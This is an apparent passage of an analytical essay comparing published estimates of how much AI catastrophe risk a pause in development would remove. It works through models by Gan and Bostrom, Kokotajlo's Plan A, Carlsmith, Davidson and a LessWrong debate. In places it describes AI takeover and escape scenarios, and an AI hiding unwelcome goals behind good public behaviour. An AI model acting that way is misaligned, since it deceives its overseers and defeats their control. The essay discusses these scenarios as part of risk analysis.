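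On this estimate, a year's pause would clearly benefit people alive today. It would remove 35 percentage points of risk, while the break-even reduction, based on the 2025 death rate, is about 0.5 points if loss of control would kill everyone. Even if research produced a tenth as much knowledge, the pause would remove about 3 points. Someone who accepts the 75% figure has little reason to oppose a pause because of ordinary deaths unless they think safety research is nearly worthless or expect the pause to backfire. At the fitted rate, a year would remove about 6 points from a starting risk of 10% and about 3 points from a starting risk of 5%.

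But the 8.3% figure follows arithmetically from the two judgments, which Lifland and colleagues offer only "for the sake of example". They say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If they had used 60% instead of 40% in their example, the same calculation would give 3.6% a month.

Treating the cap as a pause is also a strong assumption. Under the scheme that Lifland and colleagues describe, a company could meet the limit by using safer but less efficient algorithms, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaves. If such measures account for part of the fall from 75% to 40%, Gan attributes too much of it to time. The scheme would also put more of the slowdown late in the takeoff, when its designers expect extra time to improve safety more.

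### What the company does during the pause

A year without stronger models can contain very different amounts of safety work. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a company also learns from watching the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power that safety research receives, so 20 times as much power makes total learning only 2.74 times as fast. With these assumptions and the fitted rate, a 12-month pause at the start gives the following results if development then continues along its original path:

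| Use of computing power during the pause | Speed of learning | Later hazard removed | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 × normal | 40% | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | Normal | 64% | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the share freed from work on stronger models | 2.16 × normal | 89% | 15% |
| All of it goes to safety research | 2.74 × normal | 94% | 9% |

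The pause in the top row removes 18 points of risk, and the one in the bottom row removes 66. Someone who expects companies to use a pause to sell more of their existing products will therefore expect much less from it than someone who imagines a year of concentrated safety work, even if they agree on how productive safety research is. Gan chose the square-root rule and the half that needs no computing power as illustrations, so the exact gaps mean little, but any plausible rule would leave a large difference between the top and bottom rows.

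### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Uncertainty about safety productivity also makes some promises impossible to keep at the same time. For example, a government might promise both that the monthly hazard will never exceed some ceiling and that no AI milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. The second promise is a response to rivals, since Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

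In Gan's scenario, the ceiling on hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, which means a chance of catastrophe of just under 5% a month. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge must halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach it. At the fitted rate, with all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes 17.2 months.

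The two promises allow 30 months: the 18-month takeoff plus 12 months of delay. If safety research is less productive than the fitted value, the 17.2 months needed grows in inverse proportion. At half the fitted productivity it becomes 34.4 months, which exceeds the limit whatever the company does. The work takes exactly 30 months at 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted productivity. Unless the government can rule out a lower value, it can't guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline.

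Productivity of 0.57 may still not be enough, since that calculation leaves no computing power for developing the models. Gan finds one plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the original 18-month development path. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, development uses one eighth of it instead of one half, and the rest can go to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe under this plan is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Gan's results don't show whether any plan works between 0.57 and 0.69.

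If productivity turns out to be lower, the government must either miss its deadline or let the risk exceed its ceiling. In a version of the scenario where the full-speed risk stays at 75%, keeping to the ceiling requires development to run 25 months late at half the fitted productivity and 52 months late at a quarter of it. Two officials who fear catastrophe equally, and fear losing the lead equally, could therefore give different advice because one of them thinks productivity might be 0.5. A colleague who is sure it is at least 0.7 will think that official is too willing either to take risks or to let China catch up.

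The government only needs evidence that productivity is at least some minimum, not its exact value. The higher that minimum, the less customers lose from the promise. If the government could rule out anything below the fitted value, their loss over five years would fall from 13% to 4.1%.

### When the year comes

In Bostrom's multiphase model, the rate of safety progress varies with the systems researchers can study. Before AGI exists, they can study only weaker systems, and progress is moderate. Once they can study the real system, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for some weeks or months and then fast progress for about a year. When the easy problems run out, progress falls back to roughly its earlier pace for several years and then becomes very slow.

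Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 50% when the system first exists, and safety work then removes the remaining risk at an annual rate of 70% for three months, 30% for the next year, 10% for three years and 2% after that. The first year of waiting removes about 22 percentage points, the second about 4, and the sixth less than 0.4. At the 2025 death rate, the sixth year would have to remove about 0.6 points to break even for people alive today. Someone with these beliefs who cares only about those people should support the first year of the pause and oppose the sixth.

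The same person might also want to speed up AI development now. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner and then pause, because a month spent studying the finished system adds more safety than a month spent preparing for it. Someone can therefore oppose a pause today because of a belief about when safety work achieves the most, without being impatient or indifferent to risk.

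Bostrom also distinguishes two effects of safety work, making a system less dangerous and revealing how dangerous it is. In his model of testing, the true risk could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. The system fails a test with a probability equal to the true risk. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%, although the test does not change the system. Time for testing is therefore valuable even if no repair follows, provided that the people in charge would hold back a system that failed. Someone who doubts this will value the delay less.

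Gan gets a different answer about timing. A month of pause lowers total hazard if

*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of standing still for a month with the current model. At the start of the takeoff, almost all the danger is still ahead and the current model is fairly safe, so a month is worth a lot. By month 15.9 of the 18, a pause with the usual amount of safety research would do more harm than good. Little of the danger remains for new knowledge to prevent, and the model that the company would keep running is already very dangerous.

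The two models differ over whether a powerful system is dangerous while researchers study it. In Bostrom's basic version, the finished system can't cause the catastrophe until people launch it, whereas in Gan's it can escape control during any month the company operates it. Whether a late pause is the best or worst kind therefore depends partly on how well a company can contain the system it is testing, a factual question that neither model resolves.

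Lifland and colleagues favor a late pause, arguing that haste is most dangerous then and that smarter AI can help with the safety work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* likewise argues that pauses don't give the most time at the critical levels of capability. It recommends restricting research computing power and taxing the deployment of systems above a certain capability.

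Gan tests when it would be better to delay the start of a pause. In the basic scenario, a 12-month pause that moves research computing power into safety works best if it starts immediately, cutting the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. An immediate start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. If half of the safety knowledge loses its value as models get stronger, the same pause leaves a probability of about 31%, and the best start moves only to month 2.1. With both changes, the best start is month 9.2, but it lowers the probability by only about 3 percentage points compared with starting immediately. So in this model, whether safety knowledge carries over to stronger systems matters much more than the exact date of the pause.

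### What researchers have measured

Experiments on automated research come closest to measuring safety productivity. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying each one for about half an hour on a single chip. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged so that failing any one test made the whole score zero.

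The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Separately, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven faults from the same set. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts.

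In another test, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72%.

These results are good evidence that some safety research that used to take much longer now takes hours. They also bear on whether fixes carry over to stronger systems, but only across fairly small gaps in size and ability. The jump to superintelligence would be much bigger. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

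Nobody knows how to convert the scores into an amount of risk. Closing half the gap on a test of deception might remove half the danger from deceptive AI, or almost none of it if dangerous deception appears only in systems that can recognise a test. Some of the ten faults, such as social bias, probably contribute little to the risk of losing control of AI. Two people could therefore accept every number in the experiment and still disagree by a factor of ten about how much a year of such work would lower the probability of catastrophe.

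It isn't clear whether faster research makes a year of delay more valuable. If agents can fix the measurable faults in weeks, they may finish that work before any pause begins, and a pause would then give researchers more time only for the other faults. Chen and colleagues expect progress on those to be slower. Some have no test yet, and others may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each experiment takes far longer. They worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability, where researchers get feedback more easily. Anyone who shares that worry has a reason to want delay, but a month of delay would then improve safety less than the quick results suggest.

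For this slower kind of research, choosing what to try matters more, and AI is still poor at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, as judged by experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Human researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time, even though the test used only pairs on which they had felt confident and had discussed their disagreements. If experts often disagree about which of two projects is more promising, their estimates of what a year of projects would achieve should have wide margins of error.

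*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of how well models reason about questions that experiments can't easily settle, including many in AI safety. Like *TASTE*, the index measures an ability that safety research needs. A rising score would suggest that safety research is speeding up, but wouldn't show how much risk that research removes.

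Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict which faults a new generation of models will have, using only what researchers knew about the previous one, and then checking the predictions. This could help show how much safety knowledge carries over between generations. Developers could also record which fixes still work in the next generation. A few generations of such records would give a rate at which safety knowledge loses its value, at least for faults that show up before they can cause a catastrophe.

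## Estimates people have stated, and their reasons

Until developers keep such records, any estimate of how much risk a year of delay removes has to rely on judgment. Few people publish that figure directly. More often they estimate the chance of catastrophe on the present course and under some slower plan, and readers have to work out the yearly figure from the two.

### Putting the estimates on one scale

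If a delay of *n* years lowers the catastrophe probability from *p* to *q*, then

points removed per year = (*p* − *q*) / *n*

share of remaining risk removed per year = 1 − (*q* / *p*)^(1/*n*)

The second formula assumes, like Bostrom's basic timing model, that every year removes the same share.

Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out the plan. Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AIs will turn on people. If "more likely than not" means at least 50%, ten years of delay remove at least 35 percentage points of risk. This is at least 3.5 points a year, or 1 − (15/50)^(1/10)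 = 11% of the remaining risk each year. If he had 80% in mind, the figures would be 6.5 points and 15%.

The conversion is rough. "Total catastrophe" may include disasters other than AIs turning on people, in which case the plan lowers that risk by more than the formula gives. On the other hand, the deal does much more than delay AI. For instance, it makes AI research public, and some of the improvement should be credited to that rather than to the delay. Governments able to strike such a deal would also probably handle AI better in other ways.

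If the numbers are right, though, differences in values should matter little to the decision. Starting from a 50% risk, cutting the remaining risk by a steady 11% a year removes 5.7 percentage points in the first year and 1.9 in the tenth. At the 2025 death rate, the tenth year of delay needs to remove only about 0.7 points to break even for people alive today, so someone who cares only about them should still want the whole decade. In 2024, Kokotajlo guessed that a single year of delay right around the arrival of AGI would remove at least ten points. That is higher than his yearly average here, but it concerns the year he expects to matter most.

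In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, asks how much AI risk a year of delay would need to remove. He puts the ordinary death rate at 0.75% a year and the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. A year of delay then has to remove between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of AI risk, depending on which of these losses matters more to you. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for some years, though maybe not for decades, provided the risk starts moderately high and the whole world really does slow down. His figure is therefore a lower bound. From a starting risk of 20%, it equals 0.5% to 5% of that risk a year.

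He also uses this arithmetic against some people on his own side, who talk as though a 1% risk were reason enough to wait. If the risk is 1%, a year's delay would have to remove about a tenth of it to offset the other existential dangers, and about three quarters of it to offset the deaths of people alive today.

| Whose figure | Kind of delay | Catastrophe | Points a year | Share of remaining risk a year |
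|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Ten years under a US–China deal, with open safety research | AIs turning on people (without the deal), "total catastrophe" (with it) | At least 3.5 | At least 11% |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | One year, around the arrival of AGI | Doom from AI | At least 10 | At least 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2026 | The first years of an ideal worldwide slowdown | AI killing or disempowering humanity | More than 0.1 to 1 | More than 0.5–5%, from a 20% risk |
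| Barnett, 2024 | One year | Doom from AI | Perhaps 0.7 | Perhaps 7%, from a 10% risk |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 (example only) | A cap on risk, read as a one-year pause | Irreversible AI takeover | 35 | 47% |

The last row is the invented example behind Gan's fitted productivity, and nobody has endorsed it as a forecast. Barnett's row is the threshold he thought a pause might meet, so it is less firm as an estimate than the others.

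Kokotajlo's ten-year average is five times Barnett's figure in percentage points (second-to-last column), but the two are much closer as shares of the remaining risk, at 11% and 7% (last column). On these rough numbers, Barnett and Kokotajlo disagree less about how much a year of work achieves than about how dangerous AI is to begin with.

### What surveys ask instead

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers how likely AI is to end very badly and how fast they would like it to develop. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 35% preferred slower development and 27% the current pace, The Decoder reports, while 15.6% wanted much faster development, three times as many as wanted it much slower.

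Neither answer gives a person's estimate of how much risk delay removes. The probability of catastrophe only sets an upper limit on that estimate, and the preferred pace also depends on everything else the person cares about. One researcher may want AI to slow down because of propaganda and lost jobs, while expecting delay not to reduce the risk of extinction. Another may want new medicines sooner and accept that launching sooner is more dangerous.

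From 2022 to 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional questions about AI, in which forecasters estimate the chance of a disaster twice, first supposing that some earlier event happens and then that it doesn't. A forecasting panel could estimate directly how much risk a pause would remove by using the pause as the earlier event.

The question would be better if it specified the state of technology and named the policy. For example, what is the chance of catastrophe if the United States and China hold AI at its present level for 12 months while safety research continues, and what is it if they don't? Comparing the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2030 with the chance if it arrives in 2040 would show little about the effect of a deliberate ten-year pause, since AGI might arrive late because it turned out to be hard to build or because a war destroyed the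 chip factories.

### What "a year of delay" can mean

In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. All the participants thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether one could work and whether it would help.

Thousands of people, including many of the participants, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but West could find nobody to defend it. Most thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs, so the pause might not delay them. Some participants preferred a pause that would start just before AI becomes dangerous and last about as long as careful developers' lead over less careful ones. Others wanted a pause that would last until a regulator was ready to approve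 new models, or a total stop, and some wanted no pause at all.

David Manheim, who argued for the regulatory version, came away thinking many opponents had been arguing against something its supporters weren't proposing. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing, convinced him that the vast majority of the differences were about predictions, not values. That is one participant's impression of a small group that already worried about AI, but it fits how much the predictions varied with the kind of pause.

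Whether a pause raises or lowers the estimated risk can depend on who pauses. In one of Carlsmith's examples, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. Leaders of the first think extinction is 50% likely if they get there first, 60% likely if their rival does, and 10% likely if neither rushes. By these estimates, stopping alone would raise the risk by ten points, while both countries slowing down would lower it by 40. The leaders could therefore call a pause harmful or extremely valuable without changing their beliefs, depending on which kind they were asked about.

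Carlsmith uses the example to argue that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. If the rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. If it isn't, each side has reason to go slowly when it expects the other to go slowly, and to rush when it expects the other to rush. A leader's estimate of what a pause would achieve therefore depends partly on a guess about the rival. Carlsmith acknowledges that the hope of both sides going slowly disappears if the rival doesn't believe in the danger at all.

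The value of a pause also depends on what happens during it. Carlsmith wants safety research to continue, with some way of approving the next step once it is safe, rather than a total halt. This is difficult between rivals because an international inspectorate that checks American models would learn how they work. If those secrets leaked, covert projects would catch up sooner and the pause would have to end earlier. A year-long pause that allows more safety research may therefore be harder to repeat.

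People also lose more from a year of delay in some scenarios than in others. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI stops at the level of top human experts while the economy roughly doubles every year. If such AI also lowers death rates, a smaller reduction in risk would justify each further year of delay.

### Whether researchers need stronger systems first

Belrose thought safety researchers needed advanced models to experiment on. She thought the armchair work done before such models existed, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction research later took. After a long argument, Astral Codex Ten concluded that the book had made useful theoretical points but that most of its practical speculation was out of date.

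If Belrose is right, an early year-long pause removes little risk. But like Bostrom's safety windfall, this is mostly a reason to pause late.

The argument counts against a late pause only if researchers also need to see the systems in wide public use. Belrose took companies' success in making chatbots behave as a sign that alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) was going well. Other participants replied that the same training could produce an AI that is pleasant to the people who control it but has different goals. Kokotajlo gives a similar reason for doubting trial and error. A capable AI that knows its goals are unwelcome might hide them until it no longer needs to, so its good behaviour in public would be weak evidence of alignment.

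That reply weakens the case for learning by releasing systems, but it also lowers the value of a year of laboratory work. If researchers can't test for the fault that matters, they can't easily tell whether the year's work has reduced it. Kokotajlo accepts this, and it is one of his reasons for asking for a delay of years instead of months.

Belrose also expected that governments would require approval for safety research during a pause, in case it made AI more capable, and that this would slow the research. Carlsmith's kind of restraint would partly avoid this by reserving computing power for safety work and giving researchers access to strong models. People who expect a less carefully designed law should expect a year's pause to remove less risk.

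### How much AI can contribute to the work

The case for high estimates depends largely on AI doing the research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did it. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion human-level AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as humans. Each AI would do a century of thinking in a calendar year, though experiments that need long computer runs wouldn't speed up nearly as much.

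Plan A works only if the AIs working on alignment are honestly trying to help. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants AI development shut down and doubts that even a cooperative effort would succeed. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes him as expecting people and AIs who work on alignment together to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks that the right answer is probably to back off and that people are unlikely to listen to it.

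Someone unsure which of them is right would overstate the benefit of a long pause by averaging the two rates and applying the result to every year. Suppose a year removes 30% of the remaining risk if AI researchers are trustworthy and competent and 2% if they aren't, and the two cases are equally likely. The first year removes 16% on average. At a steady 16%, ten years would reduce a 50% risk to about 9%. But the risk falls to 1.4% in the good case and 41% in the bad case, which averages to about 21%. Almost all of that remaining risk comes from the bad case, where waiting helps little.

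For the same reason, finding out early which case holds would be useful. A government that learned after two years that AI researchers were producing plausible nonsense could change plans. Soares sees some hope that Plan A might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down altogether.

### Problems that may need decades

Thomas Larsen, who worked on Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Kokotajlo's reasons for so long a delay mostly concern work that must happen in sequence. Developers may change methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and after a change they may have to stop, find out what went wrong and restart a training run. Safe versions may also take longer to train. He admits that part of his argument is simply that most hard things take more than three months.

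Some people think the present generation of humans can't solve alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares propose using a pause to make people more intelligent, and then having those people work on the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it works by changing biological brains, because scientists must develop the technique and use it to produce smarter people, who then need time to do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer would avoid the slowness of biology, but an estimate Carlsmith cites puts the number of people working directly on that at fewer than 500. A large effort with help from AI might speed it up a good deal.

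Beliefs like these can't be expressed as a yearly rate of risk reduction. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% until year 25, when enhanced humans solve the problem and it drops to 20%. The average reduction is 3 points a year, but a pause of one year, or even 20, would achieve nothing. If asked what a single year of delay is worth, this person should say "nothing", and might sound like an opponent of pausing. Yet even if a quarter of the people now alive die during the wait, a person alive today would have, on average, a 60% chance of surviving both the wait and a launch in year 25, compared with 5% for a launch now. Given that forecast, someone who cares only about people now alive could favor a very long pause.

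The main reply is that no pause will last that long. Carlsmith thinks controlling computing hardware could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades, because better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed. By one estimate he uses, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would put the first figure between 17 months and nearly four years. A pause would probably also slow progress in algorithms, while AI that does its own research could speed it up.

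Larsen and his colleagues are sympathetic to a complete shutdown but recommend Plan A. In a passage hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, they say a shutdown is better if the deal will be stable and more capable AI either wouldn't help much with safety early on or would be too dangerous. They say Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and the stronger AI is both helpful and safe. These conditions are predictions, so people who fear extinction equally could still choose different plans.

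Scott Alexander has another reason to reject a permanent stop. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, humanity had a better than even chance of ending up dead or in steep decline within a century. A 50% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.7% a year, seven times Carlsmith's figure for existential risk, although Alexander's estimate also includes declines that are not existential. He expected these dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so the first years of a pause would carry much less risk from them than the average year. He thought short, well-designed pauses could help a lot.

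### When delay adds risk

Critics of the six-month pause proposed in 2023 worried that AI would jump ahead when the pause ended. Tom Davidson makes a more precise version of this argument against Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds software back from about 2030 but lets computing power grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and might take a day if it broke down in 2040.

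Davidson points out that how much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. If that risk is 99%, greater speed can hardly make things worse. Suppose that a deal halves the risk if it holds. Someone who starts from 10% thinks a breakdown would raise the risk to 50%, and someone who starts from 90% thinks it would raise it to 95%. The first person should expect the deal to increase the total risk if the chance of a breakdown is above 11%, and the second should expect this only if the chance is above 90%. So if both put the chance of a breakdown at 25%, the first will think the deal makes people less safe and the second will think it makes them safer, even though they agree about how long it will last and what it achieves if it holds.

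Plan A tries to prevent a breakdown by putting each country's data centres where the other can destroy them. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the attack. Both sides would lose their data centres in the retaliation, and later most of their factories and robots, while a few days of hesitation might let the cheating country win. He leans towards an alternative in which countries stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave less potential for a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. Its drawbacks are that software leaks more easily than hardware, and that it gives up some of the abundant computing power that makes it easier to build AI whose reasoning people can read. Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A and agrees that the world will have to slow down at some point. A person can take the danger of a breakdown seriously and still expect the deal to lower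 risk overall.

Other negative estimates depend on who keeps working during a pause. Belrose expected the researchers who care least about safety to join laboratories in countries without a pause, some of them working remotely. Belrose also expected illegal laboratories to appear inside the pausing countries and train their models on hardware abroad. If those groups catch up, the launch comes only a little later and from a worse developer. Worldwide enforcement would prevent much of this, but Belrose doubted that it was possible without something close to global tyranny. Manheim replied that past treaties had often done some good without being perfect, and that none had led to tyranny.

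Political support is harder to predict. Belrose thought the end of a pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research, and Davidson worried that presidents change and public enthusiasm fades. Barnett feared that a pause might last too long, as some temporary technology bans have, and then either collapse suddenly or need increasingly harsh enforcement. Alexander thought the fear of a world dictatorship was silly, because treaties that fail usually go unsigned or don't work.

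Carlsmith takes that fear more seriously. His greatest concern about restraint is that enforcing it across borders could concentrate AI, and the power it brings, in one project or one country. He also worries about democracies losing their lead to authoritarian rivals. Most of the estimates in the table count only AI destroying or overpowering humanity, so they leave these outcomes out. Someone who also regards a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe could estimate a much smaller gain from the same deal, or a net loss, while agreeing with everyone else about how fast safety research moves.

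## A debate examined closely: living people, a one-year pause and a 4% risk

People who publish estimates rarely have to say whether they would change their verdict if they accepted an opponent's numbers, but in a comment thread an opponent can ask. One thread from May 2025 contains enough numbers to work through. It began with Katja Grace's post *Winning the power to lose* (2025), which compared people who want faster AI to a dog that gets away from its owner and runs onto a road. The dog has won the struggle, but if it likes being alive, how well it has done depends on how dangerous the road is. Grace argued that both sides want to live and want a good future, so they disagree about facts and will share the result.

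Commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, weren't all convinced. Adam Kaufman replied that some people would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that does what we want, while others wouldn't risk a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. Knight Lee thought most of those who want to go faster expect less danger. Then Matthew Barnett, who had argued with Kokotajlo about the same subject a year earlier, favored going faster and said that such disagreements are often about values as well as facts.

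A single thread can show that people confuse the two kinds of disagreement and that numbers help to separate them, but not how common the confusion is, especially since these participants know the subject well and offered their estimates freely.

### Similar values, different leanings

Barnett's example of a value was how much it matters if slower AI delays medicine that would have saved our ageing parents and billions of others. Logan Riggs replied that, as far as he knew, he had similar values but leaned the other way. He reasoned that because about 1% of people die each year, each year of delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point to break even. He put that probability at about 10%, so a year's delay would have to remove a tenth of the risk. His support for a particular slowdown depended on how much risk he expected it to remove.

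Riggs said he was assuming that all living people count equally and that only the average outcome matters. He also admitted that he would accept a two-year delay to reduce the risk from 1% to about zero. By his own rule, a two-year delay would have to remove two percentage points of risk, and this one removes only about one. His intuitions were therefore about twice as favourable to waiting as his arithmetic. He did give the distant future a tenth of all value, but if a year's delay hardly harms that future, this lowers the reduction needed per year of delay only from 1 point to 0.9. Something else, perhaps risk aversion, must explain the rest.

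In reply, Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at 4%. On Riggs's rule, a one-year pause would then have to remove a quarter of that risk. Barnett was very sceptical that it would meaningfully lower the risk, arguing that good safety research depends on learning from systems in wide use, which a pause would interrupt. Barnett also thought that the theoretical research associated with LessWrong had done almost nothing to make existing systems safer.

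This filled a gap in the 2024 exchange under Tabarrok's post. After Kokotajlo and Barnett had agreed on a bar of 0.7 points, Kokotajlo asked which mechanisms Barnett doubted and why, and got no answer there. Kokotajlo's opening question, whether Barnett would favour one year but not ten, follows from Kokotajlo's own beliefs. He guessed that one well-timed year would give roughly half the benefit of ten. If the first year removes ten points, the other nine remove another ten, or 1.1 points a year on average, and the last of them could easily fall below the bar. But Barnett didn't share the belief about the first year, so the same values didn't lead him to favour one year but not ten.

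### A well-timed two-year pause

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Barnett's 4% comment by describing a different kind of pause. It would start once AIs could do all the work relevant to safety, and would hold back only further gains in general ability. Companies could keep using existing systems. Greenblatt estimated that two years of this would cut the risk of AI takeover by around a half, or maybe a third.

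His case depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve. He thinks AI might go from matching human experts at AI research to being vastly superhuman in less than a year, possibly less than four months. People would then have only a few months with AIs capable enough to take over safety research before having to hand that research over to them. Progress that fast would itself break the link between research and experience that Barnett cares about.

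Greenblatt estimated that without the pause, safety might get a few months at about 7% of the total effort, while with the pause it might get two years at about 70%. That is roughly ten times as long with ten times as much effort at any moment, or a hundred times as much work. He claimed only that most guesses about the returns to extra work would imply a decent reduction in risk, not that safety would improve a hundredfold.

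Greenblatt would impose the delay only if it were needed to keep at least two and a half years between full automation of AI research and vastly superhuman AI. His rule would require no pause if progress turned out to be that slow anyway, or if researchers had already solved alignment convincingly. Someone who expects slow progress could therefore accept the rule and still predict that nobody will have to pause.

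In response to Barnett's other reason, Greenblatt counted the 32 top-rated AI posts on LessWrong in 2024 and found that about seven reported empirical research and none reported theoretical research. He added that doubts about work done in advance are partly a reason to value work done later, when there are stronger AIs to study. The count is little evidence of how useful the empirical work is, but it weakens an argument based on the failures of theoretical research.

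### Redoing the arithmetic

Greenblatt put the chance of takeover at 30% if very powerful AI arrives. He guessed that a takeover would kill half of all people on average, with a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. Allowing for mistreatment of the survivors, he counted a takeover as 60% as bad as everyone dying. A 30% risk of takeover is then as bad as an 18% risk of everyone dying. If a year of delay is as bad as 0.5% of people dying, it has to remove 0.5/18, or 1/36, of the risk to make up for that harm. Greenblatt rounded this to about 1/40.

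If the risk is Barnett's 4% instead of 18%, and the loss from delay stays the same, a pause must remove 1/8 of the risk to break even. If a year of delay causes a 1% loss, as Riggs assumed, the pause must remove 1/4 of the risk.

Barnett and Greenblatt are closer here than they seem. Greenblatt puts the risk of extinction at about 6%, which he pointed out is close to Barnett's 4%. Most of the difference between 1/40 and 1/8 arises because Greenblatt also counted takeovers that leave some people alive. The number of people a takeover would kill is a matter of belief, but how bad it would be for the survivors to live under AIs is partly a matter of value. Greenblatt noted that he and Barnett disagreed about how bad a takeover is.

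### Exchanging the beliefs

Suppose Barnett and Greenblatt both count only people alive today and judge a pause by its average effect on them. We can then give either of them the other's beliefs and see whether the verdict changes. Barnett gave no number for how much risk a pause removes, so the table uses a placeholder of 2% of the risk over two years. Two years of delay subtract one percentage point at 0.5% a year and two at 1% a year.

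| Risk, as a chance of everyone dying | Share removed by a two-year pause | Points removed | Verdict if a year costs 0.5% | Verdict if a year costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (Greenblatt) | A third to a half (Greenblatt) | 6 to 9 | Pause | Pause |
| 4% (Barnett) | A third to a half (Greenblatt) | 1.3 to 2 | Pause | Proceed, or about even |
| 18% (Greenblatt) | 2% (stand-in for Barnett) | 0.36 | Proceed | Proceed |
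| 4% (Barnett) | 2% (stand-in for Barnett) | 0.08 | Proceed | Proceed |

Barnett's verdict would change to "pause" if he kept his 4% risk but adopted Greenblatt's belief about how much of the risk a pause removes, provided the harm from delay is at the lower figure. Greenblatt's verdict would change to "proceed" at either figure if he kept his 18% risk but adopted Barnett's belief about the pause. Exchanging only their beliefs about the size of the risk has less effect. Anyone who expects little from a pause would still oppose it, and someone who shares Greenblatt's optimism about a pause would change verdict only at the higher figure for harm.

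The stand-in for a tiny effect doesn't have to be exact, because any effect that could fairly be called tiny is too small to change the verdict. With the lower figure for the harm from delay, the verdict changes when the two-year pause removes about 6% of an 18% risk, or 25% of a 4% risk.

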